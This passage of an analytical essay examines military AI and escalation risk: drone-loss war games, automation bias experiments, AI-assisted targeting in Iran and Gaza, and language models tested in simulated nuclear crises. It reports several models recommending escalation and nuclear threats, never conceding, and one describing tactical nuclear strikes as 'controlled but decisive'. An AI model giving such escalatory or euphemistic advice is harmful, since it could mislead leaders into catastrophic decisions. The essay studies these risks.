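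These cases support the argument in the Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* that states have attacked dual-capable systems without causing nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to read the strikes as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. It would have had much more reason to fear a nuclear attack if the drones had been American. The paper also suggests that entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders could decide that hitting a dual-capable system is too risky. This deterrence requires people to know what they would be hitting, so it doesn't restrain a drone that finds targets by their radar signals unless someone has programmed it to avoid certain radars.

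### What AI adds to Posen's argument

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation to AI. One is the security dilemma, in which a state makes its rival less secure by trying to protect itself. AI that helps conventional forces find mobile launchers and submarines would make a nuclear-armed rival fear for its deterrent, even if the AI's owner intended it for other uses. Johnson argues that the effect depends on whether the rival believes the technology works. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures.

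Another cause is the fog of war, the confusion in which leaders have to act. Johnson thinks AI will make it worse, because leaders will have less time and more information, some of it false. In 2019, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, doctored images spread on social media during an election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. The third cause is offensive military doctrine, which AI could encourage by making attacks on an enemy's command systems look more likely to succeed.

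Better sensors and missiles would cause much of this no matter who chose the targets. A Chinese general who fears that American software has found his launchers will not feel safer because an American officer approves each strike. Johnson's article therefore exposes a weakness in the separation claim, because one side can leave every decision to attack to people and still frighten its opponent into escalating. Johnson also suggests that AI might help China's warning systems tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one, which would make a misreading less likely. Both arguments are theoretical, and Johnson does not test them against cases of AI in a crisis.

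### When the opponent shoots down a machine

There is better evidence on a related question, how states react when they lose a machine. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, opens *Wargame of Drones* (2022) with these two cases, then uses war games to test whether states respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

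He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell at a regional air operations centre. All faced a crisis between two fictional countries, in which a missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

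None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams with crewed aircraft did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. The drone teams joked about burying the survivors. They proposed diplomatic protests, shows of force or fighter escorts for later flights, because they worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. The other teams talked about retaliation and about bringing home the dead, and two of them would have sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

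Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued unharmed. Deaths therefore can't fully explain the difference. He suggests that losing a machine gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and provokes less anger. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot.

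The best-known real case only just fits this pattern. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. He said he had learned that about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyber attack instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had held their fire on a crewed American patrol plane nearby, so both sides apparently treated the drone differently from a crewed aircraft.

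The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the Global Hawk's lack of a crew kept its loss from starting a wider war. That is plausible, although the president had already ordered a retaliatory strike and might have let it go ahead. Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed and, after a crowd attacked its embassy in Baghdad, killed Iran's most powerful general.

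These results apply most directly when both sides lose only machines. They don't show that an opponent will forgive a killing by a machine, such as the one by the ship's software in the strait. The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games were also remotely piloted and unarmed, so nobody had to wonder whether they had acted on their own.

### Cheaper losses and bolder leaders

Leaders who expect a mild response may take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, when people are less careful because they don't bear the full consequences. UNIDIR (2023) warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it look less risky. The side facing the drones is also tempted to use force. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down an opponent's drone than a crewed aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk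 about his later book, summarises his conclusion that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflict.

Whether that trade makes war less likely depends on how many more incidents drones cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If drones led to three times as many incidents, each a quarter as likely to grow into a war, the overall risk would fall by a quarter. With six times as many incidents, it would rise by half. Nobody has reliable figures for either quantity. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

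The Forge argues that moral hazard makes uncrewed systems escalatory overall, and its strongest case is from February 2018. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the drone's base. Syrian missiles brought down one of the attacking Israeli jets, and Israel hit air defences and other military positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm the exchange. The drone started the sequence, but the heaviest strikes came after the loss of a crewed aircraft. An incident between machines therefore stays minor only if neither side sends people to respond to it. The RAND game also turned deadly when people were sent to respond.

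In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The Forge also counts this as escalation, but the case is weaker. Although the Russian pilots may well have flown more recklessly because the drone had no crew aboard, the United States protested and kept flying drones there, which is roughly what Lin-Greenberg would predict.

### "The machine did it"

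If a machine fires without anyone intending the attack, its owner will want to say it was an accident, but several experiments suggest that people don't readily excuse the owner. In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh found that survey respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and blamed its designers and programmers as well. César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgements of people and machines across dozens of scenarios in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). Their American participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome, so they were often harsher on a machine when the harm was accidental. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made a mistake, people blamed the driver more. An opponent might similarly blame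 an officer who was supervising a weapon and failed to stop it.

These respondents were members of the public, and the researchers had told them the facts. A government in a crisis first has to decide whether to believe there was an accident. Direct evidence on how governments make that decision is scarce, so the best guide is how they have reacted when the other side's forces did something its leaders hadn't ordered.

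During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers took it for deliberate escalation by the Kremlin and discussed bombing the missile site, but Kennedy held back. In 1988 Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called the shooting down of Flight 655 a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to fight America, which The Forge takes as proof that misread errors escalate. But about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. One common explanation is that its leaders thought the United States was about to join the war openly, in which case misreading the act led them to back down.

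In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not shoot back. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan complained that India hadn't used the hotline between them. India first blamed a technical malfunction, but months later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedure. Pakistan was probably willing to believe it was an accident because India had fired only one missile, with no warhead, at a calm moment. A salvo during a border war would have looked much more like a deliberate attack.

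Governments also have good reason to be sceptical, because if they accepted the excuse easily, a rival could attack on purpose and blame its software. An assurance like the one Bessent described, that no major operation will start without a person, makes the excuse harder to believe. If a machine does start something large, the other side will probably assume that a person ordered it.

A government can make its account more believable by doing something a deliberate attacker would not want to do. It could ground every weapon of the same type, pay compensation quickly, or hand over the weapon's record of how it selected the target. The records that the Senate committee's draft would require could help, but they may reveal how to deceive the weapon, and the opponent cannot easily confirm that they are unedited.

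### Why a state might want its control to look loose

The argument so far assumes that each government wants its opponent to believe it is in control. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, explained why a government might not want this. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described a more credible kind, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener creates a situation that may get out of its control and lead to war, and leaves the opponent to decide whether to stay in it.

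Suppose each side would lose 1,000 points in a war, and the opponent gains 20 points by keeping its ships in a disputed strait. The opponent won't believe a threat to start a war over the strait. But if the other navy switches its fleet to full autonomy, and everyone thinks this creates a 3 per cent chance of war while both fleets remain, the expected loss from staying is 30 points, so a calculating opponent would leave. The players in RAND's game who used full autonomy to show resolve were doing much the same thing.

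The threat works only if control is incomplete or appears to be. A government that could prove its captains would overrule the software in time would lose the advantage, so it has a motive to be vague about how its weapons behave just when the opponent most needs to know. The navy bears the same 3 per cent risk as its opponent until one side leaves, and the opponent can switch its own fleet to full autonomy and wait. If neither side gives way, the risks add up.

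Unlike the dangers Schelling had in mind, automation creates a risk that people can usually reduce again by changing a setting. But neither government knows how large the risk is. A side that thinks it is running a 3 per cent risk may be running a 20 per cent risk, because nobody has tested the two fleets' software together.

### Rules for encounters at sea

The most successful model for preventing misreadings is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels. Ships watching a formation had to keep a safe distance, and crews had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing. The navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement lasted partly because both sides wanted fewer collisions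 and neither had to give up any ships.

Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. Rules for encounters can't settle a dispute about who may be in an area, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. The agreement was meant to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about how far people had intended a machine's actions. Some of the 1972 rules would suit machines well. An uncrewed patrol boat could keep its gun pointed away from foreign ships, stay 2 km from them and turn aside on an agreed signal. The other navy could check all of this by watching the boat.

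It is harder for an opponent to predict behaviour that nobody sees until a crisis, such as what makes an uncrewed boat open fire. A navy has good reason to keep that secret, since an enemy who knew the trigger could stop just short of it or set it off deliberately. The two sides could publish a few fixed rules, for instance that uncrewed boats will never fire first at a crewed ship, and keep the rest secret. But a software update can change the boat's behaviour overnight, and the other navy might not find out until someone had died.

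Hotlines could help when such a rule fails, if both sides agree beforehand on what a message should contain. If a message names the type of weapon and says when all weapons of that type will stop firing, the other side can check this within minutes, whereas "It was an accident" is a claim about intentions that it would have to take on trust.

### Keeping machines away from nuclear sites

Acton and colleagues thought in 2018 that relations between the major powers were so poor that the only realistic steps were ones a state could take alone. They wanted leaders to learn before a crisis how an opponent might misread attacks on dual-use systems, and planners to allow for this. For autonomous weapons, planners could firmly exclude such systems as targets. The largest warning radars are fixed and visible in satellite photographs, so the air force in the island war could have put the coastal radar's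 coordinates on its drones' no-strike list. A commander who needed to destroy the radar would then have to ask a political leader.

The exclusion has a military disadvantage, because the radar would go on guiding fighters towards the bombers, and an opponent who learned of the rule could place ordinary air defences beside the radar. The rule is also much harder to apply to targets that move. Some Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, and the DF-26 can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. Images from a drone's camera wouldn't show which kind it had found, so a safe rule would have to exclude all these missiles, including the ones most likely to be firing at the side using the drone.

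Johnson goes further and proposes that nuclear-armed states ban attacks on one another's nuclear command systems under international law. Acton suggests a norm against cyber interference with such systems but thinks it would be very hard to define, partly because the victim may think that software meant only for spying is a weapon. India and Pakistan set a modest precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, but the lists cover sites such as reactors and fuel plants, which are much less secret than command posts.

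A state that adopts an exclusion also has to make it work almost perfectly. As in the coastal radar example, the more firmly the opponent believes the promise, the more a stray hit will look like preparation for a nuclear attack. The state would have to notice the mistake and report it before the opponent drew that conclusion, which is difficult if jamming has cut the link to the drone.

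## How machine advice shapes the decisions left to people

After the drone destroyed the coastal radar, officers in the other capital had to tell their head of government what the strike meant. She had not seen the drone or the damage, so she would decide from a summary, and software may have produced much of it. The decision about escalation would formally be hers, but that means little if she can only accept or reject a judgement that a program has already made.

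*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it notes that language models may still shape the assessments and options those people see.

### From sensor data to a recommendation

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes several levels at which AI could contribute to a decision for war. AI could detect vehicles in an image, which is usually a job for junior staff. It could find patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, as trained analysts do. It could also set out likely scenarios and recommend what to do, which is the work of senior analysts.

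In the island war, software might go from examining satellite images to recommending a strike within an hour of the radar's loss. One program examines images of an enemy base and labels 30 vehicles as missile launchers. A second compares their movements with past exercises and reports that the launchers are more spread out than in any of them. A third combines this with the loss of the radar and puts the chance of a missile attack within 48 hours at 80 per cent. A language model then writes a one-page brief that gives three options and recommends the first: strike the launchers, put the country's own missiles on alert, or wait for more information.

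The figure of 80 per cent is falsely precise. It holds only if the vehicles are launchers and the movement is unusual. If the staff would give the first assumption a 90 per cent chance of being right and the second 80 per cent, the chance that both assumptions and the forecast are right is about 58 per cent, but the head of government sees only the 80 per cent figure. There is also little data behind such a forecast, because wars between nuclear-armed states are so rare. In Afghanistan, American intelligence officers tested a program that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70 per cent accuracy, but it could learn from years of frequent attacks.

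The brief may also leave out that cloud hid half the base, or that the enemy may have spread out its launchers because it expects retaliation for the radar, which would make the movement defensive. None of its three options is to call the other government. The wording of the options matters too. "Wait for more information" sounds like doing nothing, but much the same course sounds like a policy when it is worded as "keep forces ready and demand an explanation".

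Human staffs do all of these things as well, sometimes on purpose. But a leader can ask an officer what he left out and judge him partly on his past advice. If she asks a language model the same question, she will get a fluent answer that may not describe how the model arrived at its recommendation.

### The people who connect the software to the staff

Whether the brief shows 58 per cent or 80 may depend on people whom the head of government has never met. Müller and colleagues call them integrators: the project managers, interface designers, lawyers and engineers who fit a system into an existing organisation. Integrators have to make sure that developers know what the software is for and that the leaders who use it can interpret and question what they see. Their work could include deciding whether an image is shown with its date, or which officers see a warning that the data is incomplete.

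Müller and colleagues give the example of a March 2025 group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in which senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact after an automatic suggestion. Nobody had been responsible for checking whether an ordinary phone was fit for the job.

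The Signal mistake came to light because the journalist wrote about it, but errors in advice about war can be impossible to confirm. If software classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack and the government strikes first, nobody can find out whether the troops would have attacked. The integrators therefore can't use the outcome to correct the system, and leaders may keep trusting it after it has given them wrong advice.

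### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm went off. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on machine advice in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to decide.

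In most rounds, participants first gave an answer and then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also varied at random whether the suggestion was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on what they knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know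 a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this reading, a minister who has had one briefing on AI could be more inclined to defer to it than one who has had none.

The differences are modest, though, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer can also be reasonable. In practice rounds the average participant got just over half the aircraft right, little better than chance, and anyone doing that badly had good reason to listen to an adviser. The curve therefore measures how willing people were to change their answers, which includes some sensible deference as well as bias.

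Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they looked separately at wrong advice, in the easier rounds where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public wrongly followed the AI in 9 per cent of all trials in those rounds, including trials where its advice was correct, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as sex and AI background.

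Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of the trials. This measure probably overstates distrust, because it can't separate people who doubted the AI from people who were sure of their first answer. But the result suggests that training against automation bias will not by itself teach officers when to accept advice.

The cadets' result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 per cent. A difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets may also have differed in other ways.

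Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected correct information from Aegis. That is hard to reconcile with the Navy's inquiry, which found that the crew had misread the data.

Experienced officers appear to trust AI selectively. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic deliberations, and summarises the results in Erskine's policy report. The officers trusted AI more when its use was non-lethal, when it was precise and when people oversaw it. These are stated attitudes, however, and officers who say they want oversight may still approve whatever an AI system recommends when they are tired.

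A system that is nearly always right may pose the greatest risk of automation bias. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program had reported troop movements correctly for five years, staff would trust it and would probably check its output less carefully, making them more likely to miss an error.

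None of these experiments put participants in the position of a head of government. Participants had seconds to decide, but they could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide. A leader may have hours and a room full of advisers, but she has no guide to check an enemy's intentions against. The results apply better to the sailor watching the radar screen and the analyst labelling launchers, whose errors would affect her decisions.

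### Responsibility and prudence

Erskine thinks machine advice could make wars easier to justify in two ways. Leaders may come to feel that the software shares their responsibility for the decision. And a single forecast may make an uncertain judgement seem certain, such as whether an attack is imminent enough to allow a state to strike first. Leaders could use the 80 per cent in the brief on the launchers as evidence in this way.

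In a brief for Erskine's report, she and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that deference can also become part of a government's normal procedure. If a ministry cuts the time set aside for checking predictions because they have usually been good, its staff will start to regard checks as redundant. A sceptical analyst can then do little, since the timetable leaves no time to consider her objections.

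Renic considers whether a leader might ask a machine to estimate the chance that a war will succeed, or that a limited strike will grow into one. He doubts that software can give a useful answer even to the first question, because wars have no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Software can also count tanks and money more easily than it can measure morale or luck. Renic compares this to the Vietnam War, when American officials relied on body counts and underestimated their enemy's will to fight. Good software would surely have predicted a military victory for NATO in Libya in 2011, but leaders would have learned nothing from that prediction about the country's later collapse.

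Renic accepts that people are bad at these judgements too. Western and Russian experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine in 2022. Telling a president that victory is 90 per cent likely is the same mistake whether the estimate comes from a general or a program, and Renic has no direct evidence that leaders question programs less than they question people. But his point about measurement is strong, because someone has to define success before a model can estimate its probability. If an engineer does that years earlier, the leader may never notice that she is relying on the engineer's definition.

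### What machine advice could improve

In another brief for Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make the case for AI advice in nuclear crises. Leaders often fail to see that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Wheeler and Holmes argue that AI could help leaders notice this by finding patterns in past and present behaviour. They use thought experiments based on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack.

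In the island war, such a program might report that the enemy has spread out its launchers before, after incidents in which it expected retaliation. That could be the most valuable line in the brief. But the historical examples make the task look easier than it is, because historians now know what Soviet officials feared. A program running in 1983 would have had to infer those fears from incomplete reports, as Western analysts did.

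Benjamin Zala, whose brief covers nuclear command, would limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings. They could use the warnings for purposes such as working out evasive manoeuvres. They could also use pattern recognition to check compliance with arms control agreements. Limiting the use of warnings is sensible because a government responding to a false alarm would then move a launcher rather than fire it. The opponent may still see the launcher move and interpret this as a threat, so even this restricted use carries some risk.

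The same software could support Wheeler and Holmes's use and produce the 80 per cent forecast, depending on what the staff ask it. Asking for the probability of an attack gives them a number that encourages them to respond, while asking for three explanations of the enemy's behaviour, and the evidence that would distinguish them, gives them something to investigate.

### Language models in simulated crises

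Several teams have tested what language models recommend when a crisis gets worse. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published simulations in which eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and more cooperative.

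*Human vs. Machine*, the paper on the Hoover game, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the human players in the same crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human experts, but could be more aggressive and changed with the instructions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the simulated teams lacked the disagreement that real advisers bring.

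In 2025 researchers at CSIS tested seven newer models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models tended to recommend less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro also recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two allied governments that bought different models could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis without realising that their choice of supplier was the reason.

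The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which they didn't have to follow, then simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more escalatory one and revealed this only to that side. The table shows how often each model reached or passed each of four thresholds, counting both sides when a model played itself.

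| Threshold reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

Each model played 14 sides, so 14 per cent in the last row means two cases. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, once, by the fourth turn of its game.

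No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. But the games ended with a winner and a loser, which gave players little reason to concede, whereas a real government can give up a disputed province and survive. Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, though, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

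In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 described its choice of multiple tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled but decisive" and "strictly limited to military targets". A minister who read only those phrases could easily think the plan was moderate.

Jensen and colleagues published the largest test in August 2026. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

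Of the eight models, ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use least often, in 8 per cent of answers, and GLM, from its Chinese rival Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent, a combination that the label "hawkish" or "dovish" would hide. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when given added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

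The most important finding for a government may be how unstable the answers were. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a government could probably get steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones. An official who wanted support for a tough line could exploit the instability by asking again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 15 per cent of runs in a particular crisis, an official who asks five times has about a 56 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

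### Do these tests tell us anything about governments?

Critics object that games between models reveal little about what governments would do. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The scenarios are invented, nobody dies, and the models may respond to them as fiction. Multiple-choice questions also force an answer that a human adviser might refuse to give. Models are soon replaced, so a result about GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of how its successors would behave.

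The objection is right against anyone who predicts nuclear war from Payne's games. It is weaker against a narrower use of the tests, checking whether an adviser is consistent and whether small changes in wording sway it. A government would want to know that about any adviser before a crisis, and Jensen and colleagues' results are already a reason for caution.

Existing tests show that some models recommend escalation in some settings, but not that leaders would follow such advice or would escalate less without it. To find out, researchers would need to give the same crisis to many groups of officials, provide machine advice to half of them at random, and compare their decisions. The George Mason game came closest, but it had only one team of each kind.

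### The war with Iran

The American war against Iran in 2026 is the first large field case. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses software to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg's reporting from early March, write that US Central Command used it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software key to how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Journalists also reported that month that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help suggest and rank targets.

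Before the war, Maven had already allowed an American corps with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. If 20 people working ten-hour shifts had to clear 1,000 targets a day, with one person checking each target, they would have 12 minutes per target. The number of targets is invented, and real staffs differ, but the example shows how a faster process can keep formal approval in place while leaving less time for judgement.

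Critics most often raise the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed many children on the first day of the war. Early press accounts of an American inquiry pointed to outdated target data, since the building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. What part AI played, if any, remains disputed. Outdated data could have led to the same strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials wrongly located a Yugoslav arms agency there. The public record on Minab doesn't show whether automation bias contributed, because it isn't clear whether anyone had the time and the duty to look at a recent image, or whether the way the software presented the target discouraged them from doing so.

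A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators were following policy and may not have been biased. Better training for operators would not correct a threshold that commanders had set too low.

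The public evidence from Iran is about targeting. It does not show that software advised President Trump to start or widen the war, or that he relied on machine forecasts of Iran's response. It therefore gives limited support to the claim that automated fighting can be kept separate from decisions on escalation, since machines appear to have sped up the fighting while political leaders made the decision for war. But a commander who can strike thousands of targets quickly also reaches the sensitive ones sooner, and leaders have less time between the first raid and the next decision on escalation.

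### An independent source and a first opinion

The simplest safeguard is to require confirmation from a source that doesn't depend on AI before anyone acts on a machine's warning. The House bill on autonomous weapons would require something similar for individual targets. The safeguard's value depends on how independent the second source is from the first. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, and a warning program detects 90 per cent of real attacks but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is no attack. After one alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 15 per cent. If an independent source with the same error rates agrees, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. If the second source is an analyst reading a summary from the same program, the chance stays near 15 per cent, although the head of government will hear that two sources agree.

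Independent sources may be scarce in a crisis, and an enemy can deceive several at once. A government could still record where each claim in a brief came from, so that three reports based on one satellite image count as one source.

Analysts could also write down their own estimate before they see the machine's. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiments did this with their first answers, which may be one reason most of them kept those answers. The staff would then send both estimates upwards, with the reasons for any disagreement, so that the head of government could question them. Later reviewers could also use this record to see whether people had changed their minds because of evidence or just because of the machine's estimate. But analysts who know their dissent is on file may write what protects their careers.

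Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to Erskine's report, proposes a standing team to challenge AI-enabled analysis in normal times. This is better than appointing a devil's advocate once a crisis has begun, because the team would already know where the software tends to fail. Like Jensen and colleagues, the team could ask a model the same question several times, change the order of the options and swap the countries. It is more honest to write in a brief that "the model recommended a strike in three runs out of five" than that "the model recommends a strike".

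### Time to review, and who reviews

Governments could also set a minimum time for review. Staff might have to spend an hour on any machine-generated recommendation to attack a new kind of target or a new area before it reached the head of government. The rule could not apply to a missile in flight, but it would suit the choice about the launchers, where the forecast covers 48 hours. Renic supports keeping some slack like this, because a process with no spare time breaks down when something unexpected happens. He also suggests using virtual reality exercises to find the speed at which people stop reasoning and merely approve.

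Osonde Osoba, who contributed a brief on governance, raises the most serious problem. He supports formal rules for responsible AI but describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures delay a state's response enough to weaken deterrence. An opponent who knew of the one-hour rule might try to finish an attack within the hour. Governments can reduce this risk by applying the delay only to recommendations to escalate.

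The other recommendations in Erskine's report are mostly about people. Davis wants decisions made by experts in strategy and intelligence who have enough technical training to question the software, and would prohibit automated decisions on the resort to force. Erskine wants leaders to learn that a system's outputs are data-driven guesses, and wants designers to build in reminders of this and avoid making systems seem human. Training and reminders would cost little, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that the training has to be more than an introductory briefing, since people with a little knowledge were the most easily swayed. On-screen warnings may help at first, but users tend to stop noticing a message that appears every day.

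Mitja Sienknecht, who co-wrote *Integrators at war*, proposes a permanent AI oversight body with military, legal, technical and civilian members to advise those who decide on force. It could examine the software before a crisis, when there is time to ask who defined success, which data is missing and why an option is not on the list. It would be less useful during the crisis, because another committee between the analysts and the head of government would give the leader one more summary to rely on.

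## Pressure to delegate more as a war goes on

The fifth condition for keeping automated fighting apart from decisions on escalation is that the limits on machines last. In peacetime, few officers would object to spending an hour reviewing a machine's advice, but after an army has lost a battle during that hour, somebody will propose dropping the review. Jamming also makes the limits harder to keep, because it cuts commanders off from their weapons. So do the fear that an enemy will kill or isolate a country's leaders and rivalry between states over speed.

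### Drones that lose their signal

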